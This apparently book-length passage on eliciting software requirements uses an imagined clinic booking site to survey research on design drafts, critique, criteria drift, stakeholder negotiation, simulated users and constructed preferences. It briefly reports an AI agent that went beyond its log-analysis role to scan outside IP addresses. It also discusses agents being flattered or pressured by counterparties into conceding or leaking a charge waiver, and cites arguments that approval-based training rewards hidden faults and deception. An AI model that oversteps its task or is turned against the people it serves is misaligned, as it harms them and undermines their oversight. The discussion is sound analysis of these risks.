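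People also become attached to their own ideas. In the egg experiment, several students watched their containers fail but still kept the original design and tried to improve it. One said, "I don't see any other way." Others thought of alternatives but felt they had no time to start again. Testing improved the students' containers but didn't make them explore more widely, which is partly why Dow and colleagues went on to study parallel prototypes.

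*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI-generated images, which make alternatives quick to produce, help people come up with ideas. Sixty people saw an example and then sketched their own ideas with an AI image generator, with an image search or with no help. Those using the generator stayed closer to the example than those working unaided, and produced fewer ideas, with less variety and originality.

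The results for text are more mixed. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories, some with access to story ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative and better written on average, but these stories were also more alike. The less creative writers gained the most, and highly creative writers gained little or nothing. Models have improved since both studies and may now offer more varied suggestions, but a more attractive first suggestion could also be harder to abandon.

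These experiments studied people who were making things. A client who only judges drafts may fixate less, or may accept the first decent page out of relief that the project is moving. A developer can guard against this by showing several drafts that differ in ways that matter, because drafts that differ only in their shade of blue would teach the developer almost nothing.

### One draft for the clinic

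Suppose the developer prepares three versions of the clinic's booking page, all with the same text, the same invented patients and the same made-up but realistic week of appointments. The first has photographs of athletes and a banner counting down the remaining appointments. The second has a pale background, one question at a time and a large button. The third fits everything on a single screen. The second and third can each appear with or without a menu of therapists.

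The owner chooses the second page within seconds and says the banner on the first would make a patient in pain feel rushed. All three pages fit the words "clean" and "professional", so the developer learns more from the choice alone than from the brief. The remark about the banner adds a condition that also applies to pages nobody has drawn yet, though reviewers' comments are often much less helpful than this. The owner has still put only part of the tacit requirement into words, but the developer now has an example to check later pages against.

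The owner takes longer to decide about the menu of therapists. They like it at first because it seems friendly. Then they try to book with the most popular therapist and find nothing free for nine days, while the version without a menu offers an appointment the next morning. The owner decides that new patients should get the first free appointment and that patients in the middle of treatment can choose their therapist. This preference was unformed because the owner had no real choice to make before seeing the menu and the waiting time together.

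The developer also shows the owner a screen for reminders. It says that patients who have missed an appointment before will get a text message the day before their next one. The owner approves it, as would anyone else at the clinic. The clinic's real records count missed appointments as attended, but the draft uses invented patients with accurate histories, so nothing on the screen looks wrong. More drafts with invented patients wouldn't reveal the fault, however carefully the owner looked at them. It would show only in a test run on the clinic's own files.

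## How critique turns reactions into requirements

The owner's remark about the banner gave the developer a reason as well as a reaction. Many reviewers give only a verdict, such as "I don't like it", or point to a fault, such as "this message is too short". Pointing to a fault leads to a correction in one draft. Only a reason, such as "new patients are nervous and want to know what will happen", is a requirement, because it sets a condition for the finished work. A developer who lengthens the message without learning why it should be longer will probably make the next one too short as well.

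### From "this feels cold" to a rule

Suppose the developer builds the rest of the site in the style the owner chose. After booking, patients see a date, a time and a reference number. The owner looks at this screen and says, "This feels cold."

1. The developer asks which part feels cold. The owner isn't sure, but thinks it may be the pale background.
2. The developer shows two new versions. One has a warmer background and the same words. The other keeps the background but adds the therapist's name and a sentence about what happens at a first appointment. The owner still finds the first version cold and likes the second, so the fault lies in the words.
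3. The developer asks why those words matter. The owner explains that new patients often worry that treatment will hurt, and that the receptionists reassure them on the phone.
4. The developer proposes a rule: every message about an appointment will name the therapist and explain what will happen.
5. They try the rule on the reminder text. The owner says that somebody coming for the eighth time would find the explanation irritating, so they limit it to first appointments.

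The owner's first explanation, the background, was wrong. The second could be wrong too, so it helps to change one thing at a time and to try the rule on a new case. The owner could have said what was behind "cold" at the start but hadn't thought to mention it, even though the word sounded like a tacit requirement. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) tests whether software can learn general criteria of this kind from experts' comments.

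A good teacher sometimes gives the reason for a suggestion without being asked. In the architecture lesson that Schön described, the teacher, Quist, suggested that the floor levels of his student Petra's classrooms differ by up to five feet, and added that five feet is about as tall as a child gets. Petra could also use a child's height to decide how high to place a window sill or a coat hook. But Quist did much of his reviewing by drawing, and Schön remarked that Quist reflected so little on his own method that a student could easily miss it.

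### The questions reviewers ask

Ozgur Eris studied engineers working on design tasks and sorted their questions into three classes. Low-level questions ask for a missing fact, such as how many screens the clinic's booking form has. Deep reasoning questions ask for an explanation, such as why the form asks for a date of birth before it asks what is wrong. Generative design questions, such as what the site could offer a patient who can't find a suitable time, have no settled answer yet. In a laboratory task, engineers who asked more deep reasoning and generative design questions tended to produce better designs.

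*Reflective Inquiry in Design Reviews* (Cardoso, Hurst and Nespoli, 2019) applied this scheme to 15 teams of engineering students who reviewed one another's projects. After each meeting, the teams listed every comment they had received and marked the valuable ones. On average, a team received 6.5 questions or comments from each other team present and marked 2.4 of them as valuable. Students valued deep reasoning and generative questions more than low-level ones. Teams with better projects tended to give more comments (a correlation of 0.46) and more comments that others valued (0.30).

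A comment can seem valuable without improving the design, and strong teams may be good at both designing and reviewing. The paper also cites an earlier study in which instructors tended to tell students what to do rather than ask questions. An instruction may correct a fault without teaching the student the reason for the change.

Dissatisfaction can be a good starting point for a question. In *Inflection moments in design discourse*, Cardoso, Badke-Schaub and Eris (2016) followed students who were designing new kinds of birthday celebration. The students reflected on what they had so far, which led them to ask deep-reasoning and generative questions. Those questions helped the group see the problem differently.

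### Reviewing one design or several

Clients may hold back criticism because they don't want to hurt the designer's feelings or seem negative. Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues tested whether people criticize more openly when they see several designs (*Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, 2006). Unlike Dow and colleagues, who studied the people who make drafts, they studied the people who judge them.

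The team drew three paper versions of a touch-screen heating control, all with the same functions. Of the 48 students and recent graduates who took part, 36 tried one version and 12 tried all three, while an assistant played the part of the computer by moving the paper pieces. Participants then rated what they had used, with these average scores out of ten:

| Design | Seen alone | Seen with the other two |
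|---|---|---|
| Round dials | 9.08 | 8.13 |
| Drop-down lists | 8.83 | 8.39 |
| Timelines with sliders | 7.92 | 6.89 |

The difference for the drop-down lists narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also counted positive and negative comments in half the recordings. For the timeline design, which scored lowest, the average number of positive comments per person fell from 5.8 to 2.3 when people had seen the alternatives, and negative comments rose from 1.9 to 5.1.

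In a study by Tohidi and colleagues, none of the 36 people who saw a single design rejected it, while three of the 12 who saw all three designs rejected one. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because both groups had 36 chances to reject a design, since each of the 12 saw three. The researchers also had no independent measure of the designs' quality, so they could only assume that the harsher reactions were better informed.

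The researchers had expected people who saw three designs to suggest more improvements, but found no significant increase in substantial suggestions. They counted "I would change the colours" as superficial and "I would use colours with higher contrast, to improve readability" as substantial, since it includes a reason. The clinic's owner may therefore point out more faults when shown three pages, but the developer will still have to ask why they matter.

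### Standards that change during the review

Reviewers may also change their standards as they apply them. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* They observed nine programmers using EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. Most participants worked on a prompt for picking out names, such as "Nike", from 100 tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that agreed with their marks.

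Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entries were proper nouns. One participant gave bad marks to acceptable outputs to stay consistent with earlier marks. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. This suggests that nobody can write the full list beforehand.

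In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) found the same effect with a different method. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for AI answers to several requests, such as one for advice on eating with Crohn's disease. Participants then read three answers to each request and revised their criteria. The professionals added criteria about visual formatting only after they saw the answers. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet after reading an answer that recommended it.

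But people in every group also began to ask for features that the answers happened to contain. Szymanski and colleagues therefore question how much of the change was real drift and how much was "overfitting", meaning fitting criteria too closely to the examples seen. They recommend that experts write a first list of criteria before seeing any output. The study also had no group that revised its criteria without seeing answers, so some additions may have come from having more time to think.

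It matters whether a changed criterion reflects something the reviewer has learned. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring medical cases by blood loss added the patient's age as a criterion after noticing that the same loss is more serious for a child. That criterion would be right whatever the software produced. The programmers' decision to pass outputs in which most but not all entries are proper nouns is harder to judge, because they may have realised that their rule was too strict or settled for what the model could do.

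A client who likes a page one day and dislikes it a few days later may still have the same requirements, because some apparent drift is just inconsistent judgment. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Individual scores were only moderately consistent (a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). The average score rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and the weight people gave to qualities such as originality stayed stable.

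Criteria don't always change much. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts who had already reviewed and clarified their criteria made no major structural changes to them after using the study's chatbot. The evidence supports keeping a list of criteria open to revision, but not waiting for drafts before writing the list.

### Requirements from an agent's failures

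Engineers who build AI agents can regularly find requirements by reviewing failures. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews with 36 practitioners to develop a theory called Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery, or BARD. In this theory, a team decides roughly what the agent is for, builds it, evaluates its behaviour, discovers requirements that nobody had written down, and uses them in the next round. Because an agent may respond differently to the same request, the team often can't specify an exact output, so its requirements gradually turn into tests of acceptable behaviour.

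One interviewee's team reviewed a set of failures and added a requirement that the agent avoid unfounded confidence. The product manager delayed the release. Another interviewee's agent was supposed to analyse log files, and its instructions gave it the role of an "analyst". It took the role so literally that it began writing scripts to scan outside IP addresses, and the engineer proposed rewriting its instructions.

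The ban on scanning looks like an undiscovered requirement, since few people would have thought of it. The rule about confidence seems closer to an unspoken one, since anyone asked beforehand would probably have agreed to it. Better questions at the start might have spared the first team a delay, but they might not have helped the second team.

The loop isn't universal. One interviewee with a small, well-defined project said the simple initial specification was largely right. Cannavale and colleagues relied entirely on interviews and did not examine the teams' prompts or test results, and people may remember a dramatic failure more easily than a requirement they got right at the start.

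### Faults that nobody notices

A review can produce a requirement only if someone notices that something is wrong. Most technical fields progress by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if AI kills us, it will generally be because this loop has failed, so people who want to reduce the risk should focus on how the loop can fail.

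Feedback can fail when people are rewarded for hiding problems. If a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages, they may remove the messages and let the program fail silently. Feedback can also fail when people don't know what to look for. In Wentworth's example, somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, and it works perfectly in every test, but they never ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Feedback can also come too late, as it did with leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but whose harm took decades to become clear.

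Wentworth thinks that training AI on human approval has the same flaw as the executive's bonus, because it rewards faults that people overlook. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives some support for this. It found that people evaluating a chatbot's answers tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were relevant.

The clinic's faulty attendance records are an ordinary example of this problem, since no criticism of the reminder screen would lead anyone to them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a similar gap in automated checks of AI-written medical notes. If the criteria leave out follow-up instructions, even a carefully calibrated check will miss a dropped instruction about chest pain.

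After launch, the clinic is more likely to notice the fault if it is widespread. If the records count every missed appointment as attended, nobody will qualify for a reminder, and somebody will soon ask why none are going out. If the fault affects only one therapist's patients, the other reminders will go out and everything will look normal. Patients who get no reminder won't know they should have had one. A report based on the same records would even make that therapist's patients look unusually reliable.

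Late discovery is not always a disaster, however. The clinic would lose some appointments until a receptionist wondered about the empty slots, and then the developer could correct the records. Wentworth's argument is much stronger when a fault can do irreversible damage before anyone notices it.

People can also get better at spotting problems. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, imagines a roughly human-level AI under constant observation by people who also study its internal workings. It agrees that repeated correction probably wouldn't make such a system safe, but denies that failure is certain. Passing one algebra test doesn't prove that a student understands algebra, but passing harder tests with the teacher out of the room adds evidence. The paper estimates a 25% chance of disaster from sudden jumps in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion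 about the goal. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%, but the inputs are guesses and the risks may well be related.

A response published below the essay objects that people who measure a substitute for what they care about often misunderstand how the two relate, so the evidence may mislead them. The clinic's attendance report would mislead its readers in this way. The response accepts that markets can correct faults if enough customers recognise them, but the patients who get no reminder can't recognise this one.

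The developer therefore needs something to compare the records with. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* reports that automated judges told to check medical notes for completeness were hardly better than chance at detecting missing facts. They did better when they checked each fact in the transcript against the note. For each therapist, the developer could take 30 appointments recorded as attended and check whether the therapist wrote any treatment notes that day.

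## Stakeholder meetings and conflicting wishes

The developer can answer a question of fact by comparing the clinic's records with the therapists' notes. That comparison can't settle whether patients should pay in advance, because the owner and the receptionists want different things. If the developer interviewed them separately, the owner would talk about empty appointments and the receptionists about angry callers, and neither side would have to respond to the other's concerns.

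In a meeting, people hear that their wishes conflict, and one person's remark may remind another of something they would never have mentioned alone. A meeting can also settle who has the authority to decide, and people who have agreed to a rule in front of their colleagues may find it harder to ignore. When a requirement is contested, the developer needs that commitment as well as information about what people want, because a refund rule won't work if the receptionists refuse to apply it.

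### Two meetings about a crematorium

Smulders, Reymen and Dorst (2009), in *Modelling Co-Evolution in Design Practice*, analysed films of two meetings between an architect, a client and a representative of a regulatory body about the design of a crematorium. The researchers looked for discussions in which somebody's new insight changed the problem or the solution, and found 13. These discussions took up 64% of the transcript of the first meeting and 24% of the transcript of the second, held some months later.

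In one meeting, the architect suggested that a room in the crematorium should be calm, spiritual, relaxing and meditative. The client agreed with each word, but the architect learned little from this, since almost anyone would want those qualities in a crematorium. The client then added that people sometimes come back when there is no service, just to sit quietly, and the architect proposed a built-in bench. The client already knew about these visitors, but thought to mention them only when the architect talked about a meditative room.

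The discussion of the waiting room began with a solution. The architect thought the room looked small for the project, although it met the specification. The group then found reasons to extend it by a couple of metres, such as seating mourners from successive funerals separately. The transcript can't show whether they discovered a real need or found a justification for the architect's taste.

The researchers had planned to label each remark as about the problem or the solution, but their two coders often disagreed. Much of the conversation was about how people would use the building. The client described visitors who were not on speaking terms and others afraid to sit too close to the grieving family. The architect spoke in less detail about people moving through the building. In *Beyond specification*, McDonnell and Lloyd (2014) also found that the designer and client on a seven-year project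 talked differently about how people would experience a building. A developer may therefore learn more by asking receptionists to describe a bad Monday than by asking for their requirements.

The crematorium meetings also showed where the people present needed to consult others. The client worried about the stepping stones the architect wanted at the pond, and the architect kept pointing out that there were other routes to the entrance. The client eventually accepted the stones but proposed a meeting with future users.

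Smulders and colleagues studied only one project and had no separate interviews to compare it with, so they can't show that an interviewer would have missed the quiet visitors. The architect's drawings also prompted some of the discussion.

### One diary, several meanings

People can work together without wanting the same thing. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, examined how a zoology museum at Berkeley managed this between 1907 and 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, needed specimens for research on evolution. Amateur collectors supplied some of these, and the museum also depended on a wealthy patron, university administrators and paid field hands. All of them had their own reasons for taking part.

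Star and Griesemer attributed the museum's success partly to strict standard methods for collecting specimens and partly to what they called "boundary objects". A boundary object is something that several groups use and recognise as the same thing, although it means something different to each. It has a loose structure when the groups share it and a tighter one when a single group uses it for its own work. They distinguished four types:

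- Repositories are ordered collections, such as the museum's specimens, from which each group can take what it needs.
- Ideal types are simplified descriptions, such as a diagram, that fit no single case exactly.
- Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents. Collectors and biologists could both use a map of California, but fill it in differently.
- Standardized forms make people in different places record the same information.

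The clinic's appointment diary works this way. The owner sees income in it, the therapists see their workload, and the receptionists see how many callers they will have to turn away. They can all use the same diary to run the clinic without agreeing on what makes a good week.

Loose shared wording is convenient for daily work but can hide a contested requirement. "A fair cancellation policy" could win everyone's support because each person reads it differently. The developer has to make the phrase specific enough for people to disagree, for example by showing a real Thursday's schedule on the screen and cancelling one appointment. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, her later look back at the boundary object, Star complains that many users of the term focus on flexible meaning and neglect the rest of the model, including how people move between the loose shared version and their own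 detailed ones.

### Negotiating with WinWin

Barry Boehm, who ran the 1984 comparison of prototypes and specifications, also developed a method for negotiating requirements called WinWin. While managing a large US defence research programme, Boehm had seen monthly meetings end in agreement, only for the participants to have reinterpreted it by the next meeting. WinWin leaves a written record of what each person wanted and what they agreed. Hoh Peter In and David Olson, in *Requirements Negotiation Using Multi-Criteria Preference Analysis*, describe the steps:

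1. Each stakeholder lists their "win conditions", meaning what they need from the project.
2. The group looks for conflicts between the lists and writes up each one as an "issue".
3. People propose options for resolving each issue.
4. The group discusses the options until it finds one that everyone can accept, then checks that the agreement covers the original win conditions.

Negotiation is complete when agreements cover all the win conditions and no issues remain. Groups don't always get that far. In and Olson therefore add a way to compare options. Each person scores every option from 0 to 1 on criteria such as cost, and gives each criterion a weight. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢⱼ is the score of option j on it, the value of option j to that person is:

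Vⱼ = w₁s₁ⱼ + w₂s₂ⱼ + … + wₖsₖⱼ

Their example is a hypothetical online library. The user wants documents in several formats, while the system designer wants to support only one. These are some of their scores:

| Option | Cost and time | User: functionality | User: schedule | Designer: functionality | Designer: schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum functionality | $300,000, 5 months | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
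| Simpler and more secure | $120,000, 3 months | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Intermediate | $180,000, 4 months | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Most available technology | $150,000, 2 months | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the user cares only about these two criteria and weights functionality at 0.7 and schedule at 0.3. Maximum functionality comes first with 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the most available technology comes last with 0.52. If the user swaps the weights, the most available technology comes first with 0.68 and maximum functionality last with 0.44. The designer prefers the most available technology whatever the weights, so a user in a hurry would already agree with them.

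The table also shows that the user and the designer mean different things by "functionality", since the same option gets 1.0 from one and 0.25 from the other. They should probably discuss that difference before doing any calculations. Another weakness is that a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another, even when the low score reflects something a person can't accept. Grünbacher and Seyff point out that negotiation also helps teams learn why people disagree, and that teams should repeat it because later stages bring new stakeholders and objectives.

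### Settling the refund rule

Suppose the clinic's developer brings together the owner, two receptionists and a therapist.

1. Each person writes down what they need. The owner wants to stop losing money on empty appointments. The receptionists want to stop arguing about refunds, and want patients who fall ill to be able to cancel.
2. The developer turns the conflict into a question: what happens to the money if a patient cancels the evening before? The owner had assumed that the clinic would keep it, and the receptionists had assumed that the patient would get it back.
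3. The group considers a deposit, and then a full refund for anyone who gives two days' notice. The receptionists expect arguments under both rules.
4. The owner says that an appointment cancelled the evening before is lost anyway. A receptionist disagrees. People phone every morning in acute pain, and any free appointment goes within minutes. The clinic loses money when a patient simply doesn't turn up.
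5. The owner realises that the clinic needs a warning more than it needs advance payment. The group agrees that the site will take card details at booking but no money. Patients can cancel free of charge until eight on the morning of the appointment. After that they pay, unless somebody else takes the slot.
6. The receptionists point out that they will still get angry calls from people who have been charged. The owner keeps control of the fee but lets them waive a patient's first charge without asking.

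Neither side had proposed this rule. The owner gave up advance payment and the receptionists gave up free cancellation at any time. Both had known about the urgent patients, but the owner's claim about lost appointments made them relevant to refunds. The rule wouldn't work if the owner also needed the money early.

### Silence and early agreement

This meeting went well because a receptionist was willing to contradict the owner. In the crematorium meetings, the client and the architect had equal standing. Smulders and colleagues think this made it safe for the client to make suggestions. A receptionist talking to an employer doesn't have that protection. If the receptionist had kept quiet, the others would probably have taken the silence for agreement. The developer can reduce this risk by collecting written comments beforehand and asking the owner to speak last, though with only two receptionists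 the comments wouldn't stay anonymous for long.

Groups can also agree too soon. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus gave group members partly different sets of facts about candidates for a student office. The groups tended to discuss the facts everyone already had, and often missed the candidate who would have looked best if they had pooled all their information.

At the clinic, the therapist might suggest early on that only patients who have missed appointments before should pay in advance. This sounds fair, and the meeting could end there. But the clinic's records count missed appointments as attended, so those patients wouldn't be asked to pay in advance. Nobody in the meeting knows this about the records, so a longer discussion wouldn't reveal it.

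A group can keep working without resolving every disagreement first. *Accommodating disagreement* (McDonnell, 2012) studies how two experienced software designers kept working while they disagreed. The clinic's developer could build the booking form while the refund rule is undecided, as long as somebody writes down that it is undecided.

The clinic's meeting also included no patients, although the new rule charges them. Participatory design tries to prevent this by making the people who will use a system full participants in designing it. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers worked with trade unions on the introduction of computers at work. Hartswood, Procter and colleagues conclude from four participatory design projects that a key task is to win users' effort, imagination, trust and commitment, and to share risks and responsibilities with them. If patients took part on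 these terms, they might insist on a lower fee, and the owner would have to take that seriously.

People can be invited to a meeting and still have no influence on its decisions. Till (2005) warns in *The Negotiation of Hope* that people so readily accept participation as a better way of working that they may engage in it uncritically. If one patient agreed to the refund rule without discussion at the end of a long meeting, the rule would appear to have more support than it does.

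### Simulated focus groups

Real patients are hard to recruit, but a language model can simulate many of them quickly. Elicitron, an early version of this idea from the software company Autodesk, creates simulated users and interviews them about a product. In *Elicitron*, Ataei, Cheong and colleagues (2024) tested the system on tents. Each simulated user described trying to use a tent step by step, including any difficulties, and then answered questions. One, an elderly person with arthritis, described struggling with a small zip and asked for a larger one that was easier to grip.

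Ataei and colleagues counted "latent needs", which they defined as needs that either would significantly change the design and fell outside the interview's categories, or offered an innovative insight. Simulated users produced an average of 8.8 each when the model invented the users freely, and 10.9 when the researchers specified people in unusual conditions, such as a wheelchair user. Both averages were higher than the one from interviews with 20 real people in an earlier study. That study didn't report how much its results varied, so the researchers couldn't test whether the difference was statistically significant.

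A more serious problem with the comparison is that the researchers changed the interview questions to encourage the simulated users to give specific needs and innovative insights, so the two groups did not answer quite the same questions. Inventive ideas also raise the count, whether or not users need them. A tent with lights that guide a hunter through setting it up in the dark is a good idea, but nobody asked hunters whether they needed it. In Habib and colleagues' terms, Elicitron generates requirements, and somebody else still has to do the elicitation.

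*FocusGen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated people to help designers explore images. The system has 1,000 "persona agents", each with demographic details sampled from census data and a life story written by a language model. A designer chooses a group, sets a task such as a coffee festival poster, and asks the agents what they like. Each agent answers in character, generates an image, criticises the image against the preferences it stated, and revises it up to five times.

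The resulting images were more varied than those from a generic assistant using the same process. An automatic measure of the difference between images was 58% higher on average, and 20 human judges also tended to see more variety. Sixteen creative professionals tried the system, and several found ideas they hadn't considered, such as a caffeine molecule for the coffee poster.

But the simulated people were less varied than real ones. When both groups answered open-ended questions about their preferences, the images based on real people's answers scored 0.26 for variety, and those based on the agents' answers scored 0.19. For logos, the scores were 0.25 and 0.12. Choi and colleagues suggest that the agents vary less because they share one model. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the gap may differ with newer, better models.

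The researchers also built agents from the details and preferences of 27 real people, then asked each person and their agent to rank the same images. The rankings correlated only weakly (0.26, not statistically significant). Choi and colleagues say they did not establish that the agents' images were faithful to particular people or that the agents' preferences represented real demographic groups. They propose a direct test for future work, asking people whether they prefer images made from their own profile to images made from a stranger's.

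Users can easily forget this limit. One designer called the system a good way to understand how people think without doing user research, but Choi and colleagues reject that view. Two other designers changed the gender of the agents designing a mascot for a beauty fair, and robots appeared in the agents' ideas for the first time. The designers were delighted, but the robots may have come from a stereotype in the model.

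FocusGen also leaves out the discussion that makes a focus group useful. Its agents work separately, so no agent receives another's remarks or has to answer objections. Even if every agent perfectly matched a real person, the result would be closer to a set of individual interviews.

### Objecting, consenting and being bound

A simulated patient might object, for example, that some patients have no bank card and couldn't book under the clinic's new rule. The developer can check this with the receptionists, and if it is true, it matters regardless of who thought of it. A lack of objections from simulated patients is much less useful, because it doesn't show that real patients would accept the rule.

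A simulated patient also can't consent on anyone's behalf, because no real patient gave it that authority. Its approval wouldn't make a charge fairer to the person who has to pay. The owner and the receptionists will have to live with what they agreed, but an agreement can't bind a simulated patient, since it will never miss an appointment or receive a bill.

An agent that acts for a real person differs because that person can authorise it to make an agreement. It must then stay on that person's side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) calls this the "multi-party loyalty problem" and argues that researchers have neglected it. When a company's agent negotiates with a supplier, the supplier may flatter it, pressure it or invent a deadline to win a concession. In many existing tests, whoever is talking to the agent counts as its user, so the agent scores well for helping the other side. At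 the clinic, a patient's assistant might get the booking agent to reveal that receptionists can waive a first charge, and soon every patient's assistant would ask for the waiver.

One agent may also serve several people at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that agents are usually set up for a single user. The interfaces it evaluates put everyone's messages into that one user role, each labelled with a name. But an action that helps one user may harm another, so the agent has to combine their interests. In the simplest case, it would add up how much each option is worth to the owner and to the receptionists, with a weight for each side. Choosing those weights means deciding whose wishes count for more. In the meeting, the owner openly kept control of the fee and gave the receptionists control of the first waiver. An agent that receives both sets of instructions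 and just builds a refund page has decided for them whose wishes count for more, perhaps without telling anyone.

An AI mediator would instead help people reach their own agreement. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Members of a group privately write their opinions on a political question. A language model drafts several statements meant to express common ground, and the system predicts how each member would rank them. It shows the group the statements with the highest predicted rankings, members criticise the winning statement, and the model revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

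Unlike simulated stakeholders, these were real people who could reject what the system wrote. Private comments could also help the receptionists, who might tell a mediator things they wouldn't say to the owner. But people can agree on a statement they like more easily than on a rule that costs some of them money. The clinic's solution came from a receptionist's reply to the owner's claim that late cancellations were lost. A mediator that gathered opinions separately would have to pass that claim on to the receptionists before anyone could correct it.

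## Whether the process finds preferences or forms them

The refund meeting changed the clinic owner's mind about advance payment, but not about its aim, which was to stop losing money on empty appointments. The menu of therapists is a harder case, because the owner had no view on it before seeing the booking page with and without one. The drafts may have uncovered something the owner already wanted, or the owner may have formed the preference while looking at them. In the second case, other drafts might have led to a different website that the owner liked just as much.

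### A preference the human already knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues stated the idea of a fixed preference mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers which goals would explain a person's actions. The paper turns this into a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, and it never changes. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ and has to learn from what the human does.

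In the paper's example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

- If the human makes two staples, they are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.
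- If the human makes one of each, they are worth 1. The robot infers that the human values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

The human does better by giving up 0.02 in reward to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that the best actions for a person working alone are not always the best ones to learn from.

The example of the clinic's urgent patients fits this model well. The owner knows that the receptionists squeeze them in, and gains by taking the time to explain this. Later researchers have kept the assumption that the human knows the goal. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues used it in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to make these games much easier to solve. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models ask questions to identify a person's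 "true goals", such as whether a robot should move all the packages or just some of them.

The menu of therapists doesn't fit, because the owner has no θ to know. θ could instead stand for whatever the owner would choose after seeing the options, which the owner would also have to learn. This would work for the calm page, which the owner can recognise but not describe. But it assumes that the owner would make the same choice however the developer presented the options, and psychologists have good reason to doubt that.

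### Preferences made while choosing

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran one of the best-known experiments on this question on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, gives a typical pair of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
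| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

The two bets, a safer one and a long shot, were each worth nine chips on average. People first chose which one they would rather play, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of the time they put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot. Someone answering from a fixed ranking would have put the bets in the same order both times.

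This probably happens because people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough, whereas people making a choice pay more attention to the odds. In a later study, offering prizes such as a restaurant dinner instead of money cut the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%, presumably because a dinner doesn't suggest a price as readily as a sum of money does.

Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists and might have made people behave oddly. The reversals still occurred, though other researchers eventually got rid of them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may have helped people find out what they preferred, or the penalties may just have taught them to be consistent. The clinic's owner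 will probably commission only one booking site, so they won't get that practice.

Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The owner surely wanted a site that doesn't lose bookings before anyone asked, but the way a developer asks about the therapists could well affect what the owner prefers. The owner may think of friendliness and say yes when asked whether patients should be able to choose a therapist, but may say none when asked how many extra days a patient should wait for that choice.

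Slovic, Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory compared people who help others express their values to architects, who build something, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. This gives the helper more responsibility. Similarly, the philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that if a doctor's explanation of a treatment helps form the patient's preference, the doctor should be aware of this and avoid dominating the patient.

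People sometimes give answers that reflect no preference. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same response more than once. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. They classed the first case as no preference and the second as a constructed preference, since a neutral answer can seem balanced at one time and evasive at another.

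Those are extreme cases. When people rated the harmfulness of two requests with the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the score pairs were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Carelessness could explain some of these differences, but Ghafouri and colleagues also found them among people who passed attention checks.

### The Fantasia argument

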